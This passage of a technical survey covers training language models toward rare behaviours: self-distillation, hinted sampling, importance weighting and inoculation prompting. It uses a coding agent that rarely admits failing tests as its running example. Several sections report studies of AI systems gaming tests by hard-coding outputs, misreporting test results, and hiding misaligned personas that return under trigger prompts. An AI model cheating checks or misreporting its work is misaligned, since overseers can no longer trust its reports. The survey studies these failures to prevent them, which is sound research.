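Interpreting the sum as a reward requires three assumptions. The first is that the teacher's and student's predictions both come from one joint distribution over outputs and contexts. Shen and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and call it a modelling interpretation, since training does not guarantee it. It implies that the teacher's predictions, averaged over all possible contexts, must equal the student's. He, Li and colleagues (2026), *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, report results that are hard to reconcile with this. They gave Qwen3 models the solution either to the current problem or to a random other one. Among tokens whose probability changed noticeably in both cases, over 91% changed in the same direction, and both kinds of solution mostly made words such as "wait" and "maybe" less likely. If every available solution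 makes "wait" less likely, no average over those solutions can match the student's prediction.

Second, the two copies must have the same parameters. If the teacher is a delayed copy, the sum also includes the difference between the two versions of the model.

The third assumption is that outputs which make the context more probable are the ones the developer wants. Shen and colleagues show how this can fail in a coding problem, where the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as high as the choice of algorithm. Both would fit almost any other program as well as a correct one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *VASPO* that the teacher may give a high probability to a step that is only useful to someone who has the solution. The student might take that step and then be unable to continue.

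*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) treats the log-ratios as potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are best. The usual guarantee requires the potential to have the same value at the end of every output, but here its final value is log P(c|x, y), which differs between outputs. Adding the log-ratios to a task reward can therefore change which policy is best.

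### One token and the two directions of KL

Suppose the student gives a refusal opening such as "I can't" a probability of 0.05, and the teacher gives it 0.80. Treat it as a single token and all other openings as one alternative. Then

KL(teacher ‖ student) = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.05) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.95) ≈ 1.91 nats,

KL(student ‖ teacher) = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.20) ≈ 1.34 nats.

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms. The two values are fairly close, but their effects on training differ much more. In the table, the teacher stays at 0.80 while the student's refusal opening becomes rarer. "Push" is the rate at which the loss falls as the log-odds of the refusal opening rise.

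| Student's probability | KL(teacher ‖ student) | Push | KL(student ‖ teacher) | Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.91 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.21 |
| 0.1% | 5.03 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.0083 |
| 0.01% | 6.87 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.0011 |

With KL from teacher to student, the push is the difference between the two probabilities, so it stays near 0.80 however rare the token is. The push from KL in the other direction shrinks almost in proportion to the student's probability. A developer who wants to strengthen a very rare opening therefore has good reason to use KL from teacher to student. But this also trains the student towards everything else the teacher is likely to write, including steps that make sense only with the context.

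*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that minimising KL from student to teacher amounts to maximising the teacher's log-probability plus the student's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. This allows an update that needs less compute because it scores only the sampled token. A sampled refusal opening scores ln(0.80/0.05) = +2.77, and any other opening scores −1.56. The average push is still 0.21, but 44% of batches of 16 rollouts contain no refusal opening. In those batches, refusal becomes more likely only because the sampled openings become less likely.

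A common safeguard can reverse the effect on rare tokens. To stop a few tokens from dominating the loss, many implementations cap each token's contribution to KL(teacher ‖ student), with caps in the experiments below ranging from 0.06 down to 0.0000001. A capped contribution no longer changes with the student's parameters, so it has no gradient. He and colleagues show that the capped loss has the same gradient as an uncapped one with a different target, in which each capped token has probability

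(teacher's total probability on capped tokens) × (student's current probability).

The refusal opening contributes 0.80 × ln 16 = 2.2, far above any of these caps. Its new target is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, below the current 0.05, so training would make the opening slightly rarer even though the teacher gives it 80%. With a cap of 0.05, training raises the opening's probability only once the student already gives it more than about 75%. The cap is worth checking first when using self-distillation on a weakly supported behaviour.

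### Why the whole behaviour need not appear in a rollout

A loss over the whole vocabulary raises the probability of a refusal opening even when the rollout begins "Sure, here's how", because the first position is the same in every rollout and the teacher assigns a probability to every token that could go there. Refusal is the easiest case because the first few words often determine whether the model refuses. OPSA and On-Policy Consistency Training are related methods for safety behaviours.

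For behaviours that take several steps, the student still has to reach the point where each step is possible. Suppose a coding agent has to run the full test suite, open the log and report the failure, and has a 0.05 probability of taking each step once it has taken the previous one. The complete behaviour occurs in one rollout in 8,000. Of 16 rollouts, all reach the first decision, but on average only 0.8 reach the second and 0.04 reach the third. Whole-output scoring would almost certainly find no success among them. Self-distillation can raise the probability of the first step straight away, and if that reaches 0.80, about 13 of 16 rollouts will reach the second decision. The behaviour can build up one step at a time in this way, provided the context makes the teacher favour each step.

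Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, prove a result about what one such correction can achieve. Let Q(a) be the average score of the outputs that continue with token a, and V the average of Q over the policy's choices. Reweight each token by Q(a)/V and move the policy a fraction η of the way towards the result. The average score then rises by

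η × Var(Q) / V.

If a refusal opening always leads to success and every other opening to failure, V is 0.05 and Var(Q) is 0.0475. Moving a tenth of the way to the target adds 0.095 to V, which brings the success rate to 14.5%. If every next token leads to an equally good outcome, the variance is zero and there is nothing to gain at that position. This happens late in a harmful answer, after the student has given the dangerous details. A teacher can still assign a higher probability to stopping, but it cannot remove what the student has written. The theorem describes an ideal target, which a teacher given extra context only approximates.

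Radevski and colleagues capped training rollouts at 1,024 tokens, and 69% of the rollouts they analysed reached the cap before stating an answer. With a cap like this, a behaviour that belongs in the final report of a long coding session would get no direct training.

### Verified answers and feedback

Shen and colleagues compared GRPO with SDPO (self-distillation from feedback) on science questions and tool use. The feedback was the correct answer or the expected tool call. Averaged over five tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 47.5% before training, 58.4% after GRPO and 66.0% after SDPO. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 30.4%, 54.6% and 63.8%, in the same order. In biology, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 25.8% to 29.4%, while SDPO raised it to 51.8%. The scores after training are the best reached at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic for both methods.

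To reduce the reward for generic phrases, Shen and colleagues also computed the teacher's log-probabilities with an unrelated problem in place of the original, and subtracted a tenth of each token's log-probability from its score. This raised the averages by another 1.0 point for Qwen3 and 4.4 for OLMo. Subtracting half made the results worse.

The teacher doesn't need to see the full solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* compared complete solutions, averaging 657 tokens, with hints of 18 to 39 tokens that gave only a strategy, a way of framing the problem, or its category. In the main runs, the best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. Giving only the final answer came within 0.2 points of the full solution at both sizes. At 1.7 billion parameters, the full solution was best. The full solution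 produced the largest initial KL divergence between teacher and student at every size, so a large divergence doesn't show that a context is useful.

### Incorrect solutions from a stronger model

If the context helped because its answer was correct, wrong solutions should help much less. Radevski and colleagues tested this on two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 students, one for text and one for questions with images. They used solutions by a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as context. They chose problems that this model had solved in some attempts and failed in others, so that the correct and incorrect solutions covered the same problems.

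| Training | Context or demonstration | Text, change in points | Images, change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-distillation | Expert, correct | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| Self-distillation | Expert, incorrect | +1.95 | +2.98 |
| SFT | Expert, correct | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| SFT | Expert, incorrect | +0.56 | +0.93 |
| Self-distillation | Student's own, correct | +0.83 | +1.02 |

Incorrect expert solutions helped almost as much as correct ones when used as context, and both helped more than the student's own correct solutions. The gains were largest on image problems that the expert could solve and the student originally could not. Correct contexts added 11.8 points on these problems and incorrect ones added 11.1, while SFT on incorrect solutions added only 2.1. But correctness can't explain all the SFT results, because correct demonstrations did the most harm on text.

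Radevski and colleagues then measured the direction in which each context would push the student's token probabilities. On image problems, the pushes from a correct and an incorrect solution had a cosine similarity of 0.72, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.77 for two independent correct solutions and 0.34 when one solution was to a different problem. Replacing only the final answer in a correct solution barely changed the push, with a similarity of 0.98. The answer takes up few of the tokens in a rollout, and for the other tokens, a nearly correct solution favours much the same steps as a correct one.

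The incorrect solutions were probably close to correct, because the expert had solved every problem at least once. The result is also weak evidence about contexts for honesty or refusal. In a coding agent's closing report, the behaviour being trained is in the few tokens that state whether the tests passed, so a context that gets the test result wrong could train the model to misreport it.

### A switch in the style of thinking

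Some of the improvement requires no reference solution. Zhang and colleagues tested six versions of the context for each problem, ranging from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace, and added a control in which the teacher used thinking mode but had no reference. Qwen3-1.7B answered directly during training and used thinking mode in the tests. The control gained 1.8 points, the bare answer and the complete trace each gained 2.4, and a polished solution gained 3.1. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over the control was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six versions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training the direct-answer mode with scores from thinking mode also strengthens thinking mode, because the two share parameters.

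Shrestha and Tessier found something similar in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained and tested in direct-answer mode. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.4% when a thinking teacher saw the correct solution, and to 60.3% when the teacher saw no solution. With a teacher in direct-answer mode, the average rose to 59.5% when the teacher saw the correct solution and to 67.6% when it saw a solution to a different problem. They trained each condition only once. With a thinking teacher, the correct solution did help smaller models on several mathematics benchmarks.

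He and colleagues go furthest, arguing that privileged teachers change the length of a student's reasoning rather than its knowledge. When they minimised the uncapped KL from teacher to student, Qwen3-1.7B's answers shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With a cap of 0.0000001, the divergence from the teacher grew during training, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6% as its answers more than doubled in length. They then deliberately trained models to move away from the teacher, which raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 23.1% to 67.1% at best. This worked even when the teacher was given solutions to unrelated problems. The strongest version eventually made every answer run into the length limit, and accuracy fell to zero.

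These models answered with thinking mode off. Radevski and colleagues measured an untrained Qwen3-4B at 70.8% on the same competition with thinking mode on. Moving away from the teacher may therefore have recovered an ability the model already had. That would support the idea of a switch but make the gain less impressive.

### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) attribute the worse reasoning to models expressing doubt less often. They counted ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to 100 fairly hard problems. The model averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 of these words per answer without help, but only 1,873 tokens and 8.8 of these words with a full solution in its prompt.

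Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers written without help left its AIME 2024 accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.0% compared with 54.8% before. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view cut it to 20.2%. Those answers were confident because the solution was available, and the model learned to write as confidently without it. On-policy self-distillation with full solutions also lowered AIME 2024 accuracy, by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Accuracy fell less when the detailed reasoning was removed from the solution.

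To test whether the missing words were a cause, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during ordinary GRPO training. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. Zhang and colleagues instead removed or reduced the loss at such words, which barely changed how often the model used them and did not improve accuracy. The two results are compatible because the second change discouraged the words less but did not encourage the model to use them.

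Kim and colleagues also explain why SDPO succeeded on chemistry questions. These come in only six main types, so a model can learn a short routine for each. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B learned quickly with self-distillation on up to 128 mathematics problems, but its training score fell behind GRPO's at 512. Even after self-distillation on the full set of 14,000, it scored lower on unseen competition problems than it had before training.

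For the coding agent, a context that contains the finished bug fix could have a similar effect. The teacher would be unlikely to favour rechecking the work, and the student could learn to report success as confidently as the teacher does. Using a short instruction to report failures as the context instead avoids that particular risk.

### Where the accounts conflict

The results conflict most clearly on the effect of using solutions to other problems. In Shrestha and Tessier's experiment, replacing the correct solution with an unrelated one raised the average by 8.1 points. In two comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by about two points. The experiments used different model sizes, thinking modes and caps on the loss. Zhang and colleagues set the cap at 0.05, while Shrestha and Tessier set it at 0.0000001 with their direct-answer teacher. He and colleagues saw students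 move away from the teacher at that lower value. If the same happened in Shrestha and Tessier's runs, the unrelated solution helped by giving students something better to move away from, so the gain doesn't show that it makes a better teacher. Shrestha and Tessier's measurements only partly fit this explanation. The student's changes pointed against the correct solution's influence, or nearly at right angles to it, at 8 and 1.7 billion parameters, but in the same direction as it at 4 billion.

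The claim by He and colleagues that the context transfers no knowledge is harder to reconcile with Radevski and colleagues' image experiments, which used neither a cap nor a thinking-mode teacher. In those experiments, expert solutions produced about three times the gain of the student's own solutions, and a solution to another problem gave only about a quarter of the usual training signal. They did not train a student on mismatched solutions, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the content of the context matters in at least some settings. In their text experiments, where the teacher used thinking mode, a mismatched solution kept about half the signal.

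### Letting a grader decide the direction

Several methods address these problems by using the teacher only to adjust updates that a grader has approved. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes RLSD, in which the checked result of the whole output determines whether its tokens become more or less likely, and the log-ratio determines only by how much. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes weighting each token the teacher suggests by its effect on the student's expected reward. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the reward-weighted target from KL-penalised reinforcement learning but replaces the starting model with the teacher, so that reward can correct the teacher's mistakes.

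Wu and colleagues trained a separate model, called a critic, to predict from an unfinished answer whether the student would succeed without help. The teacher then adjusts only the updates that already make a token more likely. This method beat PPO by an average of 2.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas plain self-distillation reduced average accuracy.

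For rare behaviours, the drawback of these more reliable methods is that they again depend on sampling a success, whereas self-distillation over the whole vocabulary can work without one. RLSD scales GRPO's advantages, so it gets no signal from a group of failures. In Wu and colleagues' method, failed rollouts normally have no positive updates for the teacher to adjust. Tan and Hong use one of the student's own successes as the context, and switch off their extra loss when a group contains none.

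## Sampling under a changed prompt and training under the original one

When a behaviour is so rare that whole batches of rollouts contain no example of it, a developer can make it common by changing the prompt. For the coding agent that admits a failed test in 2% of its rollouts, the procedure is:

1. Add some text c to the original prompt x, such as the instruction "report every failing test".
2. Sample rollouts under x and c together.
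3. Score the rollouts and keep the good ones.
4. Delete c from the prompt.
5. Train the model to produce the kept rollouts under x alone.

If the instruction raises the admission rate to 90%, a batch of 16 rollouts contains about 14 admissions instead of 0.3. The added text can also be a correct answer, a written policy or part of a solution. Here, "hinted" rollouts are those sampled with any such addition.

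The model writes the whole output with the extra text in its prompt, unlike the teacher in on-policy self-distillation. The grader therefore receives complete successful outputs, but the rollouts are off-policy for the original prompt.

### Answers as hints in STaR

STaR used this procedure for problems the model could not solve. For multiple-choice questions, Zelikman and colleagues marked the correct option in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that led to an answer. They then removed the mark from the prompt and added the successful examples to the training set.

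The hints helped most where the model started with almost no successes. After one round of training with hints, GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model did poorly on sums of a given length until it had learned the next shorter length. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, hints raised the share of training questions with usable reasoning from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy was 10.7% with hints and 10.1% without. The difference was small mainly because the hints seldom produced a success; hinted reasoning made up only 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems.

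Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at a higher temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. This produced more answers that were correct despite faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained on samples drawn without hints at the normal temperature. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless.

A hint can also weaken the check. If the prompt contains the answer, a response that ends with that answer is poor evidence of good reasoning. The problem is worst when the model could often have guessed right, and Zelikman and colleagues list tasks with only two possible answers as an unsolved case. Responses written by a model that can see the solution may also sound more confident than they should, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. For the coding agent, the grader can compare the report with the test log. An instruction to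 report failures doesn't change the log, so the check stays as strict as before.

### A safety policy in Beam's training data

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same procedure for refusals. Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters and public weights. Following the earlier Deliberative Alignment method, Reflection put its safety policy in the system prompt, the part of the prompt that holds standing instructions, and had a model write several candidate answers with reasoning for each request. A language model judge discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A separate model then rewrote the remaining reasoning as general thinking about safety that no longer recited the policy. Reflection then removed the policy from the prompt and ran SFT.

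The rewriting deals with a side effect of deleting the added text. Reasoning written with a policy in the prompt tends to cite that policy, and a model trained on the reasoning without the policy would learn to cite a document that isn't in its prompt. Similarly, the coding agent could learn to refer to a request nobody made if many of the admissions it wrote with the hint began "As you asked, here are the failing tests".

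Reflection built the requests over several rounds. In each round it trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the data. In multi-turn conversations, it trained only on the last answer, so the model could learn to refuse after earlier answers it should not have given, without learning to give those answers.

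These examples made up 1.6% of the SFT data for a safety model, which Reflection later merged with a second model trained for capability. Reflection does not identify the model that wrote the answers. Even if the model in training wrote them, another model rewrote the reasoning, so the examples are partly demonstrations. In ThinkSafe, which is covered with the matched experiments on refusal, the model in training writes its own safety examples.

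The finished Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, but two training stages after SFT also affected these rates. RL raised the refusal score on harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The merger then lowered the refusal score by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. It is therefore hard to tell from the final figures what the SFT examples contributed.

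### The importance weight for a hinted output

Hinted rollouts come from π(y|x, c), but the developer wants to improve π(y|x). Importance sampling connects the two. For any quantity f(y),

Σ π(y|x) f(y) = Σ π(y|x, c) × w(y) × f(y), with w(y) = π(y|x) / π(y|x, c),

where both sums run over all outputs y. The identity holds because π(y|x, c) cancels, provided the hinted model gives some probability to every output that matters. An average over hinted rollouts, with each weighted by w, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average under the original prompt.

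If the instruction raises the coding agent's admission rate from 2% to 90%, admissions have an average weight of 0.02/0.90, or about 0.022, and other reports have an average weight of 0.98/0.10, or 9.8. The weighted share of admissions is 0.90 × (0.02/0.90) = 0.02, the original rate. Full correction therefore removes the whole increase in admissions, but the estimate can still be much more reliable than one from sampling under the original prompt.

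In the one-parameter model, for example, basic REINFORCE gives an average push of 0.0196 towards admission with either kind of sampling. With 16 rollouts under the original prompt, the standard deviation of the push is 175% of that average, because most batches contain no admission. With 16 hinted rollouts, where every admission has the same weight of 0.022, the standard deviation is 8% of the average.

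The weights also penalise outputs that reveal the instruction c. If we read the log-ratios as Bayes' rule, w equals P(c|x) / P(c|x, y). An admission that begins "As you asked" makes the instruction much more probable, so its weight is very small.

### How a few outputs come to dominate

Actual admissions don't all have the same weight. An output's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small per-token differences multiply. *VESPO* (2026) points out that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with output length. A few rollouts can then have nearly all the weight in a batch.

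*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) measures this with the effective sample size, which is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With 16 equal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) is 16. If one weight is far larger than the rest combined, the ESS is close to 1, and the estimate is about as noisy as one from a single rollout. *PipelineRL* (2025) divides the ESS by the number of samples, so on-policy data gives exactly 1.

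Suppose the logarithm of the weight has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then the mean of w is e^(μ + σ²/2) and the mean of w² is e^(2μ + 2σ²). For a large sample, the ESS as a share of the samples is the square of the first divided by the second, or

e^(−σ²).

If an output has 400 tokens whose log-ratios are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a change of about 10% in the token's probability), the variances add up to 400 × 0.01 = 4, and e^(−4) is about 0.018. A thousand hinted rollouts are then worth about 18 on-policy ones, and 2.3% of the rollouts carry half of the total weight. At 1,000 tokens, the ESS falls to 0.0045% of the number of rollouts, so a developer would need about 22,000 rollouts for an ESS of 1. Real log-ratios are neither independent nor equally variable, so these numbers illustrate how fast the problem grows with length and are not predictions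 for any particular run.

A small batch can also hide the problem. The outputs with the largest weights are rare, so most small batches miss them, and the weights look more even than they are.

### Full correction, partial correction and none

The target distribution for training is the hinted policy multiplied by a weight. The table shows the effect of four such weights on the coding agent's hinted rollouts before a grader removes any. Each weight is simplified to one value for all admissions and another for all other reports.

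| Weight on each hinted output | Distribution proportional to | Share of admissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w (full correction) | π(y∣x) | 2% |
| The smaller of w and 1 (truncated) | the smaller of π(y∣x) and π(y∣x, c) | 17% |
| √w (tempered) | √(π(y∣x) π(y∣x, c)) | 30% |
| 1 (no correction) | π(y∣x, c) | 90% |

Full correction optimises the expected reward under the original prompt, as ordinary RL does. With no correction, the model learns to imitate the hinted model, as in context distillation. If the grader discards every report without an admission, all four rows reach 100%. The choice of weight then determines how much each admission affects training, relative to other admissions and to outputs for other prompts.

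STaR and Beam's SFT stage do not correct for the changed prompt. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that training on hinted reasoning could be seen as an off-policy estimate of the RL objective, but their loss contains no importance weights. Omitting the correction avoids the variance problem and strongly reinforces the rare behaviour, but it also trains the model to copy everything else the hint changes, including the style and confidence of its answers.

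*Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images with the help of code, corrects each token's update by a ratio, which is the token's probability without the hint divided by its probability under the old model with the hint. Suppose the model gives a refusal opening a probability of 0.05 without the hint and 0.80 with it. The ratio is then 0.0625, which reduces the push on the opening's log-odds from 0.95 to 0.06 each time the model samples it. The hinted model samples the opening 16 times as often, so the average push is the same as in ordinary on-policy training. Without the correction, it would be 16 times as large.

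*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) uses a regularised form of the same ratio. If every ordinary rollout for a problem fails and some hinted ones succeed, the successes replace an equal number of the failures in the group, which gives GRPO a training signal it would otherwise lack.

*Stable Asynchrony* notes that clipping and truncation limit the influence of extreme weights but introduce bias. Truncating at 1 reduces the influence of outputs that the hint made less likely, but has no effect on those it made more likely, because their weights are already below 1. GRPO's usual clipping also has little effect on well-scored tokens that the hint made common, because their ratios start far below the upper limit.

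*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) instead evens out the weights by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1, chosen so that the ESS reaches a set target. In the example with a log-variance of 4, taking the square root of the weights cuts the log-variance to 1 and raises the ESS from 1.8% to 37% of the samples. The model then trains towards a compromise between the hinted and unhinted policies.

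Papers disagree about whether to correct tokens or whole outputs. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) presents token-level correction as an approximation that avoids multiplying hundreds of ratios. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) calls it a misuse of importance sampling that adds noise, because the reward belongs to the whole output. It instead weights each output by the geometric mean of its token ratios. *VESPO* objects that this makes the weight insensitive to length. With a ratio of 0.99 at every token, the true weight is 0.018 after 400 tokens and about 10^(−18) after 4,000, but the geometric mean is 0.99 in both cases. None of these options is both exact and stable for long outputs.

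A developer can also reduce the mismatch by choosing hints or outputs more carefully. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) uses hints that suggest a strategy but reveal no part of the solution, which is meant to keep the guided outputs closer to the model's own. It adds hints only when the ordinary rollouts are all wrong, and computes the update under the original prompt. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) samples with and without a hint and, in its simplest version, keeps a hinted output only if it scores higher than every unhinted one for the same problem. These filters limit hinted text to cases where it can improve on the unhinted outputs, but the text they keep is still off-policy.

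### Why the prompt in the update matters

If the developer leaves the instruction in the prompt during training, the model can fit the same admissions without changing much, because it already admits failures in 90% of its rollouts under that prompt. Inoculation prompting uses this effect to stop a model from learning a bad behaviour.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran SFT on outputs that showed both a useful skill and an undesired behaviour. They added an instruction asking for the undesired behaviour during training and removed it for evaluation. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B on coding solutions that passed the visible test by returning a fixed value. The model learned to cheat when trained with the standard prompt, but it cheated less and solved more problems correctly when the training prompt told it to write code that only passes the given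 test. With two of the four instructions, it solved problems better than before training, even though every training solution was a cheat. The method also worked on sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

They explain the results with a simple model. If training makes the outputs under the training prompt match the data, then

change under the original prompt = k × (rate in the data − starting model's rate under the training prompt),

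where k measures how well the change carries over from the training prompt to the original one. Suppose every training output for the coding agent admits the failure, and k = 1. Training under the original prompt closes a gap of 98 percentage points and brings the admission rate to 100%. If the instruction to report failures stays in the prompt, the gap is only 10 points and the rate under the original prompt ends at 12%.

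In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 across eight traits and four combinations of data and instruction, and somewhat lower for large changes. The formula also predicts that an instruction that elicits the bad behaviour more strongly protects against it better. In four comparisons, the correlation between elicitation and protection was between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, the untrained base model did not follow the instructions, yet some of them still gave protection when used in training.

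The formula does not capture all the effects of an instruction's wording. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". An instruction meant to keep a model from learning one behaviour can also block a desired behaviour that usually comes with it. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on empathetic, playful answers and asked for playfulness in the training prompt, the model also failed to learn empathy, because the starting model's playful answers were already more empathetic.

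In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt contained "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. An instruction to capitalise had the opposite result. They attribute this to the instruction making the matching trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

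However, the trait does not disappear. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models trained on data that would otherwise lead them to identify as Hitler, using an inoculation prompt about answering as a well-known 20th-century person. Without a system prompt, none identified as Hitler. With the training prompt restored, they did so 90% of the time, and close paraphrases also brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that restore a suppressed behaviour tend to put the model into an internal state similar to the one during training. This evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

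If a model learns to show a rare good behaviour only when instructed, training has failed for a developer who wants more of that behaviour. A coding agent trained with "report every failing test" still in its prompt might admit failures reliably when told to but rarely otherwise. Deleting the instruction before the update trains the model to show the behaviour in response to the original prompt.

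### Recontextualization and window shifting

Inoculation prompting works on a fixed set of outputs. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) sampled under one prompt and updated the model under another, which they call recontextualization. According to Wichers and colleagues, applying the idea during RL can reduce reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grader). A developer can sample under a prompt that discourages a bad behaviour and train under one that is neutral or even encourages it. Prompt removal, as in STaR and Beam, is the special case where the training prompt is the original one.

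If the size of the update depends on the gap between the training answers and those the training prompt normally produces, a prompt that asks for the opposite of the good behaviour should strengthen that behaviour more than the original prompt does. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh tested this idea in *Research note on window shifting training* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 500 answers of a chosen length, with added phrases that asked for shorter or longer ones. On logarithmic scales, the change in answer length plotted against the gap closely fit a straight line with a slope of about one half. For example, when the training answers were a quarter as long as those the phrase normally produced, the trained model's answers became about half as long.

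The larger shift had a drawback, because training on fairly short answers under phrases that asked for very long ones also taught the model to disregard requests about length. The standard deviation of its average lengths across different requests, divided by their mean, fell from 0.81 to 0.29, whereas after training without any added phrase it was 0.89. When Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh then asked for short answers, the best contrary phrase reduced length by 19.0% and ordinary fine-tuning by 20.1%, so the contrary phrase had no advantage. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, ordinary fine-tuning produced clearly shorter answers than any of the added phrases, although the choice of training settings may explain part of the difference.

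They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 honest solutions to coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. The system prompts they used had very different effects on how often the original model cheated, but after training, the models cheated at similar rates whichever prompt they had trained with. The formula predicts different rates, so it evidently does not hold for every behaviour. Training on honest solutions sharply reduced cheating under most prompts, which may have left too little cheating for differences to show.

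Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh describe a related experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, who selected the best of several sampled outputs and fine-tuned on them. With outputs sampled under a neutral prompt or one that discouraged cheating, training under a prompt that encouraged cheating led to less cheating than training under a neutral prompt when the test prompt was neutral or encouraged cheating. When the test prompt discouraged cheating, training under the neutral prompt led to slightly less cheating. Training the coding agent on admissions under the instruction "do not mention failing tests" might raise the admission rate a little further, but it would also train the agent to disobey its instructions, so the original prompt is the safer default.

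### How faithfully prompts reproduce rare outputs

Even when a hint makes a behaviour common, the hinted examples may look nothing like the rare ones the model produces without the hint. Comparing them requires the distribution of the model's unhinted outputs that show the behaviour, in their original proportions. Rejection sampling draws from this distribution.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how closely various methods approximate it. They sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B and labelled them for seven behaviours that a program can detect, such as containing a profanity or a Chinese character. They chose 21 tasks from these, with behaviour probabilities ranging from about 10^(−5) to 10^(−1). A sampler had to show the behaviour in at least 10% of its outputs. They computed the KL divergence in both directions between the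 sampler's successful outputs and the true ones.

No method closely matched the true distribution with few model calls. System prompts written by a language model needed few samples, but stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls, when their outputs were still far from that distribution. SFT on true examples kept improving, but because such examples are so rare, it took about a million calls to catch up with prompting. Several more elaborate training methods from earlier work did no better overall than SFT.

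In one task, the model had to explain a slang phrase, and the target behaviour was using a profanity, which occurred in about 1 of 18,000 responses. After 3.7 million calls, SFT reached a KL divergence from the sampler to the true distribution of 4.3 nats. The selected system prompt used 19,000 calls and had a divergence of 25.2 nats. This divergence is the negative of the average log-weight, so it indicates how well importance weights could correct the mismatch. The 400-token example above corresponds to only 2 nats, while responses in this benchmark had at most 50 tokens. If the log-weights were normally distributed, 25 nats would mean a variance of about 50 and an ESS of roughly 10^(−22) times the number of samples, which makes exact correction of prompted outputs infeasible in a case like this.

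Xun and colleagues found that choosing at random among several good prompts covered more of the true distribution than using the best one. They also blended the sampler's predictions with the original model's for a number of opening tokens, then let the original model finish alone. This brought the outputs closer to the true distribution for every method they tried it on. A comparable approach for the coding agent would be to use the instruction only until the report begins to mention the failed test.

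Prompts also produced large divergences in models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, although these tests covered only two tasks per model and no training methods. The small model did even worse with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. For one harmful behaviour, an explicit instruction never reached the 10% threshold.

These results are only indirectly relevant to training, because Xun and colleagues wanted realistic examples of rare behaviour to study. A developer may be content with an admission that the model would have worded differently under the original prompt. But a large divergence means that SFT on prompted outputs changes much besides the rate of the behaviour.

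### Splitting promising outputs without changing the prompt

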